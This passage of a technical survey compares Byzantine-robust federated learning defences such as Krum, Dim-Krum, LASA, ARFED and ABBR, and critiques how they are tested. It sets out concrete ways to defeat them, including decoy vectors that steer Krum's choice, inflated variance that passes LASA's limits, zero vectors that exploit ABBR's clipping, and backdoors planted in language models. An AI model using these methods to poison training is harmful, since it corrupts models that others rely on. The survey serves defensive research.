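With 20 clients, four of them malicious, the coefficient proved for Krum\* is 8. For the two-layer network above, the whole-vector bound would allow an error of about 28σ in every convolutional parameter if the dense layer had none, while the layer-by-layer bound allows about 2.8σ. This calculation uses Euclidean distance, so it accounts for splitting the vector by layer but not for switching to cosine distance.

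García-Márquez and colleagues argue instead from the angle α in Krum's original proof. They prove that splitting the vector by layer preserves resilience, with α equal to the largest angle for any layer. They expect this angle to be smaller than the whole vector's, because sin α grows with the square root of the number of parameters. But sin α also depends on the length of the gradient, and one layer's gradient is shorter than the whole gradient. The whole vector's noise-to-gradient ratio lies between the lowest and highest ratios of its layers, so the worst layer's angle is at least as large as the whole vector's. Their argument for cosine distance also has a gap, because it assumes that clipping makes all updates equally long, when it leaves the shorter half unchanged.

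Their experiments test the two changes separately. The table shows Krum's accuracy (%) without attackers, averaged over the last ten rounds. The task in CelebA-S is to classify whether a celebrity in a photograph is smiling, and in its non-IID version each client holds photographs of one celebrity.

| Dataset | Krum | Layers only | Cosine and clipping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.4 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 87.1 |
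| CelebA-S, IID | 91.3 | 92.0 | 91.2 | 91.7 |
| CelebA-S, non-IID | 72.4 | 71.2 | 87.0 | 88.5 |
| Handwritten digits, non-IID | 89.9 | 92.3 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Clothing | 85.2 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |

The largest gain, 16 points, is on non-IID CelebA-S. Most of it comes from cosine distance with clipping, which raised accuracy by almost 15 points, while splitting the model into layers alone lowered accuracy slightly. Splitting helped more on CIFAR-10, where the network spreads its parameters over many layers. García-Márquez and colleagues attribute the better results of cosine distance on digits and clothing to that network's large dense layer, which still has 1.6 million dimensions after the split.

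When malicious clients trained on random labels, the combined method reached 88.7% on non-IID CelebA-S, compared with 72.3% for Krum. Splitting alone reached 84.1%, 13 points more than it reached without attackers. An attack should not improve a model, so some of these differences probably come from variation between runs, which the tables do not report.

García-Márquez and colleagues also report a 12-point gain for Bulyan on CIFAR-10. Their version of Bulyan averages the five updates with the lowest Krum scores without trimming, so it is Multi-Krum with m = 5. Splitting alone did not improve it.

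They tested only random-label attacks, not an attack confined to a small layer, where splitting should help most. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the main argument for splitting.

### Testing each layer for outliers

Isik-Polat, Polat and Kocyigit (2021), in *ARFED*, use layers to find suspicious clients but still accept or reject each client as a whole. The server measures how far each layer of a client's model has moved from the global model. For each layer, it finds the first and third quartiles of these distances, Q₁ and Q₃, and treats a distance as an outlier if it lies outside the range

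Q₁ − 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁)

If any layer of a client's model is an outlier, the server excludes that client for the round and averages the remaining models. In a test with a three-layer digit classifier, an honest client's distances almost always stayed inside the range, while those of a client trained on wrong labels almost always fell outside it.

ARFED does not need f as an input, and Isik-Polat and colleagues say it makes no assumption about the proportion of malicious clients. But if more than a quarter of the clients are malicious and send very distant models, Q₃ is itself one of their distances, and the upper limit rises far enough to admit them all. ARFED also ignores direction. An honest update and its exact reverse are equally far from the global model in every layer, so the test cannot distinguish them.

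LASA, by Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation*, can reject one layer of a client's update and keep the others:

1. For each update, the server keeps the k parameters with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero.
2. For each layer, it measures the length of what remains and the share of non-zero parameters that are positive.
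3. It subtracts the median over all clients from each measurement and divides by the standard deviation.
4. It averages the layer over the clients for which both results are within set limits.

Dividing by the standard deviation lets the server use the same two limits for every layer, even though layers differ greatly in size. The share of positive parameters partly reflects direction. If seven of a layer's ten remaining parameters are positive, the share is 0.7, and it falls to 0.3 if an attacker flips the sign of all ten. But if the share is 0.5, flipping every sign changes neither the share nor the length, so neither test detects it.

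Attackers can also inflate the standard deviation. If 16 of 20 clients send vectors of the same length in some layer and the other four are attackers whose vectors share a much larger length, the attackers' lengths are exactly 2.5 standard deviations from the median, however large they are, so a limit of 3 would let all four through.

Xu and colleagues prove a robustness coefficient of order cₖ(1 + f/(n − 2f)), where cₖ is at most 1 and shrinks as the server keeps fewer parameters. But keeping too few parameters harms the model, because the server discards parts of honest updates. In their experiments, LASA was more robust than the defences they compared it with, on both IID and non-IID data.

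### Comparing only the parameters that differ most

A harmful change doesn't have to follow layer boundaries. Zhang, Su and Sun (2022), in *Dim-Krum*, let the server choose the parameters to compare. They studied backdoors in language models, and explain why these are hard to detect with what they call relative backdoor strength. This is the shift Δ that the backdoor causes in a parameter, divided by the honest standard deviation σ. If the noise is normally distributed, the probability that a backdoored value is closer to the honest mean than an honest client's value is

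2 Φ(Δ/(√2σ)) Φ(−Δ/(√2σ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The result is 36% for a shift of one standard deviation and 3% for a shift of three.

In their measurements of image backdoors, the malicious client stood out even when they compared all parameters. With language backdoors, the malicious client was closer to its neighbours than a typical client was, and it stood out only when they compared just the small fraction of parameters that changed most.

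For each pair of clients, Dim-Krum therefore finds the 0.1% of parameters that differ most and averages their absolute differences. It adds up each client's distances to its nearest neighbours, as Krum does, and includes totals from earlier rounds, giving older rounds less weight. The server averages the best-scoring client with its neighbours and adds random noise in every round except the last. In the two-layer example, the attacker's expected distance to honest clients would be about 12% above normal by this measure, compared with 2.2% by ordinary Euclidean distance.

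Zhang and colleagues ran tests with ten clients, one of them malicious, on four text-classification datasets with four kinds of backdoor. On average, the backdoor worked 94.4% of the time with plain averaging, 53.7% with Krum and 18.4% with Dim-Krum. Accuracy on ordinary text was 84.6% with Dim-Krum, about two points lower than with the other two methods. Krum was slightly better against one attack, which changes only the model's representation of a single rare word.

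The hardest backdoor for existing defences to stop used an ordinary sentence as its trigger. It worked 99.9% of the time when the server compared all parameters, 89.1% when it compared a tenth of them, 48.1% with a hundredth and 22.2% with a thousandth. These runs all included the memory and the noise. Without the memory, the success rate with a thousandth rose to 52.9%, and without the noise it rose to 64.2%, so choosing the right parameters accounts for only part of the improvement.

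Non-IID data weakened Dim-Krum. With a Dirichlet concentration of 0.9, which makes the clients only moderately different, average backdoor success rose to 57.3% and accuracy fell to 78.3%. Backdoors succeeded more often against Krum, at 69.6%, but its accuracy was higher, at 81.7%. When data are non-IID, the parameters that differ most may reflect differences between honest clients' data, and Dim-Krum gives all the weight to these parameters.

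### What splitting costs

Testing each layer separately produces more false alarms. If the honest distances are normally distributed, ARFED's range wrongly excludes about 0.7% of them in each layer. With three layers, the server would reject about 2% of honest clients per round. With 60 layers and independent tests, it would reject about 34%. Distances in different layers are usually correlated, which lowers this figure. A deep network still needs wider limits than a shallow one, however, and wider limits let more attacks through.

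Running Krum separately on each layer also gives attackers more chances. If Krum selects a malicious client 5% of the time, whole-vector Krum returns a malicious model in one round out of 20. With 60 layers and the same rate for each layer, about three layers in a typical round come from the attacker. That may be less harmful than an entire malicious model, but it could be enough for a backdoor that needs only a few layers.

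Even without attackers, layer-by-layer Krum can assemble a model from layers that different clients trained. Suppose a hidden unit has incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3 in one client's model, and weights 6 and 1 in another's, so both contribute 6x for positive x. If the server takes the incoming weight from the first client and the outgoing weight from the second, the unit contributes only 2x, while the opposite combination contributes 18x. Plain averaging also mixes the clients, but here it gives weights 4 and 2 and a contribution of 8x, which is closer to the original 6x.

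This problem should be small with FedSGD, because all clients start from the same model and the effects of small changes in different layers are nearly additive. It becomes more serious when clients take many local steps and the layers within each client's model adapt to one another. In the experiments by García-Márquez and colleagues, clients trained for ten passes over their data per round, and splitting still raised Krum's accuracy in most settings, so any harm from mixing layers was smaller than the benefit in those settings.

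### When finer scoring helps

Finer scoring works best when a harmful change is confined to a small part of the network and is large compared with the spread among honest clients there, as with the 3σ shift in the convolutional layer. If an attacker spreads a small change over the whole network, scoring the parts separately makes it harder to detect. Suppose the malicious client shifts all 1,010,000 parameters by 0.2σ. Its expected squared distance rises by 2%, both over the whole vector and within each layer. With independent noise, the squared distance varies randomly by about 0.14% over the whole vector, so the rise is obvious there. Within the convolutional layer it varies by about 1.4%, because fewer parameters average out less noise, and the same rise is easy to miss.

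A backdoor can also change only a few layers, and by too little to stand out even there. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, found that backdoors carried by a few layers still worked between 52% and 95% of the time when the server ran Multi-Krum on each layer separately. Checking layers separately removes the noise from other layers, but honest clients' models still differ within each layer, and a harmful change can hide among those differences.

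Aggregating each parameter separately does not solve this either. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, reports that the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean cannot effectively stop attackers who take part repeatedly. None of the robust aggregation rules it tested was reliable against backdoors whose trigger the attacker optimises during training.

A server could avoid testing every layer if it could identify the critical ones. *FedSurrogate* (2026) tries to find them by measuring how much clients' updates differ in direction within each layer. It clusters clients using only these layers, then runs a second check to catch attackers it missed and readmit honest clients it wrongly flagged. If it still classifies a client as malicious, it replaces only the critical layers of that client's update with those of a similar honest client, so the model can still learn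 from the remaining layers. The second check matters because updates from honest clients with different data also differ in direction, and large differences can make a layer look critical even when nobody is attacking.

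## What the server must know, see and compute, and how the defences are tested

Krum can't score a vector until someone has chosen f, the number of malicious clients the defence is set to tolerate, because each score uses n − f − 2 neighbours. The first premise is that at most f of the n clients in a round are malicious, but the server doesn't know the true number, called b here.

### Setting f too low or too high

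If f + 1 attackers send an enormous value, a trimmed mean discards only f of them, and the remaining one enters the average. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* uses this kind of example to prove that a rule built for f malicious clients may have unbounded error when the actual number, b, exceeds f.

Krum has a slightly larger margin because each score ignores the f + 1 most distant vectors. Suppose one attacker sends the vector it wants chosen and the others send remote decoys. Each remaining client's score can ignore up to f + 1 decoys. With f + 2 decoys (b = f + 3 attackers), every score has to include at least one, and the attackers can place the decoys so that Krum selects their chosen vector.

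For example, suppose four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, one attacker sends −1 and two send −50. With f = 0, each score uses five neighbours. The value −1 scores about 2,417 and the lowest-scoring honest value, 0.8, scores about 2,584, so Krum returns −1. With f = 2 it returns 1.0, even though there are three attackers.

A cautious operator might therefore set f high, but this has a cost even when nobody attacks. In the earlier example, 16 clients sent 0 and four sent 1, and a rule with a guarantee for f = 4 had to return 0. If all 20 clients are honest, the true mean is 0.2, so the squared error is 0.04, a quarter of the variance. In general, no rule set to f can guarantee a robustness coefficient below

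f / (n − b − f)

which is 0.25 here and would be 0.67 with f = 8. The upper bound proved for Krum\* is 6(n − b)/(n − b − f). With 20 honest clients it rises from 6 at f = 0 to 10 at f = 8. Multi-Krum with m = n − f also averages fewer honest vectors as f grows.

The same paper tested the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, a trimmed mean and attackers that sent random noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Uneven" means a Dirichlet concentration of 0.1, and "even" a concentration of 10.

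| f | No attackers, uneven | No attackers, even | Four attackers, uneven | Four attackers, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Setting f one too low ruined training, while setting it three too high lowered accuracy by 2 points on even data and 11 on uneven data. This favours a high setting if an attack is likely, but setting f to four when there were no attackers lowered accuracy by 17 points on uneven data. The experiment didn't include Krum.

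### Estimating f from the distances

ArKrum, which Yang and Imam (2025), in *Secure and Private Federated Learning*, propose, estimates f from the vectors themselves. The server does the following for each client i:

1. It sorts the squared distances from client i's vector to the others and finds the middle value.
2. It discards any distance that lies further above the middle value than the smallest distance lies below it.
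3. It splits the remaining distances into a low group and a high group, choosing the split that leaves the least variation within the groups. The split gives an estimate fᵢ.
4. It computes a Krum score from the n − fᵢ − 2 nearest neighbours.

The server then picks the client with the lowest score and averages the n − fᵢ vectors nearest to it. Step 2 is the main addition to an earlier version, rKrum. That version tended to set f too low because a few very large distances could raise the split point, leaving less extreme malicious vectors in the low group.

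Step 2 can also discard honest clients. In the earlier example, five honest clients sent values from 0.8 to 1.5 and two attackers sent 6. The squared distances from the client at 1.0 to the other six are 0.01, 0.04, 0.04, 0.25, 25 and 25. The limit is below 0.1, so the server drops the honest client at 1.5 along with both attackers.

The estimates also differ from client to client, so the scores can be sums of different numbers of distances. A client with a high estimate needs fewer neighbours and may get a low score for that reason alone. Attackers who send identical vectors might be able to exploit this.

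Yang and Imam tested ArKrum with 100 clients, 48 of them malicious, on handwritten digits and on the sentiment of tweets. When the attackers sent random noise, ArKrum did about as well as Multi-Krum given the true number of attackers. When the attackers trained on wrong labels, every version of Krum failed, including those given the true number, though plain averaging still worked in one of these cases, on non-IID digits. So a correct f was not enough against malicious vectors that resembled honest ones. The tests used only one value of b, so it is hard to tell how well ArKrum's estimate follows the true number.

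### When the server samples clients

In cross-device learning, b varies from round to round even if the malicious share of the population stays fixed. If 10% of a large population is malicious and the server draws 20 clients at random each round, b is two only on average.

| Malicious clients in the round | Share of rounds | Chance of at least one such round in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 | 32% | Almost certain |
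| More than 4 | 4.3% | Almost certain |
| More than 6 | 0.24% | 91% |
| More than 8 | 0.006% | 6% |

With f = 4, twice the average, about one round in 23 has more than four malicious clients. Most of these rounds have five or six, too few for the decoy attack. But seven are enough, and a run of 1,000 rounds will probably include a round with at least seven. Even with f = 8, the most Krum's condition allows for 20 clients, there is a 6% risk that at least one round in the run has more than eight.

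Experimenters often set f to the average number of malicious clients per round. *SWB-DM* (2026) proposes another aggregation rule and compares it with Krum, setting Krum's f to the number of sampled clients times the malicious share, rounded down. In this example that gives f = 2, which is too low in about a third of rounds.

*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) warns that malicious clients can destroy the whole training run if they form a majority in a single round. It adds that almost all methods with proven robustness either need nearly every client to take part in each round or rely on extra assumptions.

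Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how many clients the server should sample. Let β be the malicious share of the population, and let T be the number of rounds. With probability at least p, no round contains more than f malicious clients if f/n lies between β and one half and

n ≥ ln(T/(1 − p)) / D(f/n, β)

where D(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)) measures how far the tolerated share is from the true one. For β = 0.1, 1,000 rounds and 99% confidence, the server can sample 260 clients and set f to a fifth of them, or sample 40 and set f to two fifths. The smaller sample is cheaper, but the coefficient proved for Krum\* is 18 instead of 8. Allouah and colleagues also found that, beyond a certain size, larger samples bring little further improvement.

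All these figures assume that the server is equally likely to select any client. Phones take part only when they are idle and charging, while an attacker can keep its devices available all day. If honest phones are available a tenth of the time and malicious ones always, an attacker with 10% of all phones has about 53% of the available ones. The server would have to limit how often each device takes part, but an attacker can get around that limit by registering more devices. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that defences based on clients' past behaviour also typically assume that the server samples clients independently each round.

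The server can avoid some of these problems by storing vectors from absent clients. *SWB-DM* keeps each client's latest momentum vector and aggregates the stored vectors of the whole population, so the malicious share no longer depends on which clients take part. But many of those vectors are out of date, and a phone that joins only once never updates its own. The server can also clip the changes between rounds, which limits the damage that even a malicious majority can do. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* argues that an existing method for surviving rounds with a malicious majority needs large batches or gradients computed on all of a client's data.

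### When the server may see only the sum

Krum needs the distance between every pair of clients' update vectors, but many federated systems are designed to hide individual updates from the server. An update can reveal a lot about the client's data, sometimes enough to reconstruct training examples. Secure aggregation hides each update by having clients add random masks that cancel in the total. With two clients, one sends u₁ + r and the other sends u₂ − r, where r is a random vector that only they know, so the server can recover only the sum u₁ + u₂.

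Plain averaging needs only the sum of the clients' vectors, but Krum needs the distances between them, which the sum doesn't determine. The masks also hide malicious vectors as well as honest ones, so a system has to choose between masking and Krum or find a way to compute the distances without revealing the vectors.

*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents ABBR, which computes the distances with two servers that must not collude. Each client splits every parameter into two random-looking shares that add up to the true value. For a parameter of 0.3, it might send 5.1 to one server and −4.8 to the other. The servers can add and subtract shares without communicating, but they must exchange messages for each multiplication. A squared distance takes one multiplication per parameter, so computing it directly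 for every pair of clients is extremely slow.

ABBR therefore shortens the vectors first:

1. Both servers generate the same random table of +1s and −1s, with d rows and k columns.
2. Each server uses the table to combine its shares into k sums per client. This takes only additions and subtractions, so the servers exchange no messages.
3. The servers jointly compute distances between the shortened vectors and run Krum, FLAME or another filter on them.
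4. They clip some of the accepted updates and add up the full-length shares.

The value of k depends on the number of clients and the acceptable error, but not on the size of the model. Zhang and colleagues set k to 1,599 for ten clients and 3,240 for 128. The table compares ABBR with direct private computation of Multi-Krum for one round with 32 clients and a network of 11 million parameters.

| | Direct private computation | ABBR |
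|---|---|---|
| Running time | About 4.1 hours | About 2.2 minutes |
| Data exchanged between servers | About 16,100 GB | About 3.7 GB |

ABBR reduced accuracy only slightly in most tests. Without attackers, adding ABBR lowered Multi-Krum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.2% to 78.0%, and FLAME's from 77.9% to 75.4%. Under the attacks tested, the filters mostly did as well with ABBR as without it.

But those attacks didn't include A Little Is Enough, where small differences in distance matter most. With k = 1,599, shortening the vectors typically changes a squared distance by about 3.5%. In the earlier two-layer example, an attacker who shifted every parameter by 0.2σ raised its squared distance by 2%. That increase was obvious when the server compared full vectors, but an error of 3.5% could easily hide it.

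The clipping in step 4 also has a weakness. ABBR shrinks any accepted update longer than the median to the length of the shortest update that any client sent. By sending a vector of zeros, a single attacker can make the server shrink all those longer updates to zero, even if the server rejects the attacker's own vector.

The design also needs two operators whom clients trust not to combine their shares. With a single server, the clients would have to do the secret computation among themselves, which is a heavy burden for phones.

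### The cost of comparing every pair

The arithmetic is much less of a problem when the server may see the vectors. With n = 100 clients and a model with d = 100 million parameters, there are 4,950 pairs of vectors, so Krum computes, squares and sums about 5 × 10¹¹ coordinate differences per round. This is roughly 50 times the work of averaging, but a modern graphics processor can do it in seconds or less if the data is already in its memory.

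Memory is the harder constraint. At four bytes per parameter, the 100 vectors take up 40 GB. An averaging server can add each vector to a running total as it arrives and then delete it, so it stores only about 0.4 GB. Krum can't finish any score until the last vector arrives, so the server must keep all 100. With 5,000 clients, there are about 12.5 million pairs and the vectors take up 2,000 GB.

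Random projection would not speed up an ordinary server with 100 clients. With ABBR's settings, k would be about 3,000, so shortening the vectors would take about 3,000 additions per parameter for each client, while comparing the full vectors takes only about 50 differences. Projection helps ABBR because the additions require no messages between servers.

### Six weaknesses in published tests

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences and found six common weaknesses in the papers' experiments. They then re-tested three defences: the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover, which tries to repair a model after an attack. They mainly used the attack by Fang and colleagues, usually with 20% of clients malicious.

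| Weakness | How common it was | What the new tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets, especially MNIST digits | About 30% of papers | With the trimmed mean and FedAvg, the attack cut accuracy by under 1% on MNIST and by up to 50% on other data |
| IID data | About 50% | On clothing images, accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 59% as the data became more uneven |
| Slow training with FedSGD | About 40% | On MNIST, an attack cost 15 points over 2,000 rounds of FedSGD but 2 points over 50 rounds of FedAvg |
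| No test with a large population of devices | About 76% | With over 300,000 clients, plain averaging was unharmed when fewer than 2% were malicious |
| Simple attacks, such as random noise | About 40% | An attack designed against FLDetector escaped detection completely in several settings |
| Only overall accuracy reported | About 96% | On data dominated by one class, accuracy under attack was 48% overall but averaged 27% across classes |

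Khan and colleagues write that around 30% of the papers rely solely on MNIST, but only six of the 50 papers (12%) in their own list do. Many more use it with other datasets.

These weaknesses distort the test results in different ways. Easy data and simple attacks make a defence look stronger than it is. Slow training gives the attacker more rounds, which can exaggerate both the danger of an attack and the benefit of defending against it. When a test has few clients, it seems normal for an attacker to control a fifth of them, but in the largest test that would have meant taking over about 60,000 devices.

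The results changed most for FLDetector, which relies on clients' past updates. On images of digits and clothing, it found every attacker and flagged no honest clients, even after slight changes to the images or labels. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset in which each client is a different writer, it missed every attacker. Khan and colleagues explain that honest updates were further apart on FEMNIST, so malicious ones were easier to hide.

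FedRecover also did worse on harder data. After an attack on MNIST, it restored accuracy from 80% to 91%, close to the original 92%. On CIFAR-10 it remained 19 points short. In one comparison, retraining from scratch with only honest clients reached about 80% accuracy, while FedRecover reached 76% with the same number of exact client updates.

None of the three defences is Krum, so these results don't measure its robustness. But Krum's 2017 experiments share most of their weaknesses, including IID data, FedSGD and easily detected attacks.

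### What a fair test needs

A fair test of a whole-vector filter should start with no attackers, comparing the filter with plain averaging on the same data. Otherwise, it is impossible to tell how much accuracy the attack costs and how much the filter does. The remaining requirements follow from the ways these filters fail:

1. The clients' data should differ, preferably because it comes from real users or institutions, and the task should be harder than MNIST. Results should include accuracy for each client and class, and how often the filter rejects each honest client.
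2. The attackers should know the scoring rule. At a minimum, they should try small pushes repeated over many rounds, identical vectors from colluding clients, changes confined to a small layer, and a backdoor.
3. The experimenter should fix f before choosing the number of attackers, then vary that number from zero to above f. If the server samples clients, the malicious share of the population should stay fixed while the number in each round varies.
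4. Training should use a well-tuned algorithm and run several times with different random seeds. The reported accuracy should be that of the final model, not of the best round.
5. The test should state the running time, the memory, and whether the server sees individual vectors. A filter that needs them can't simply be added to a system that uses secure aggregation.
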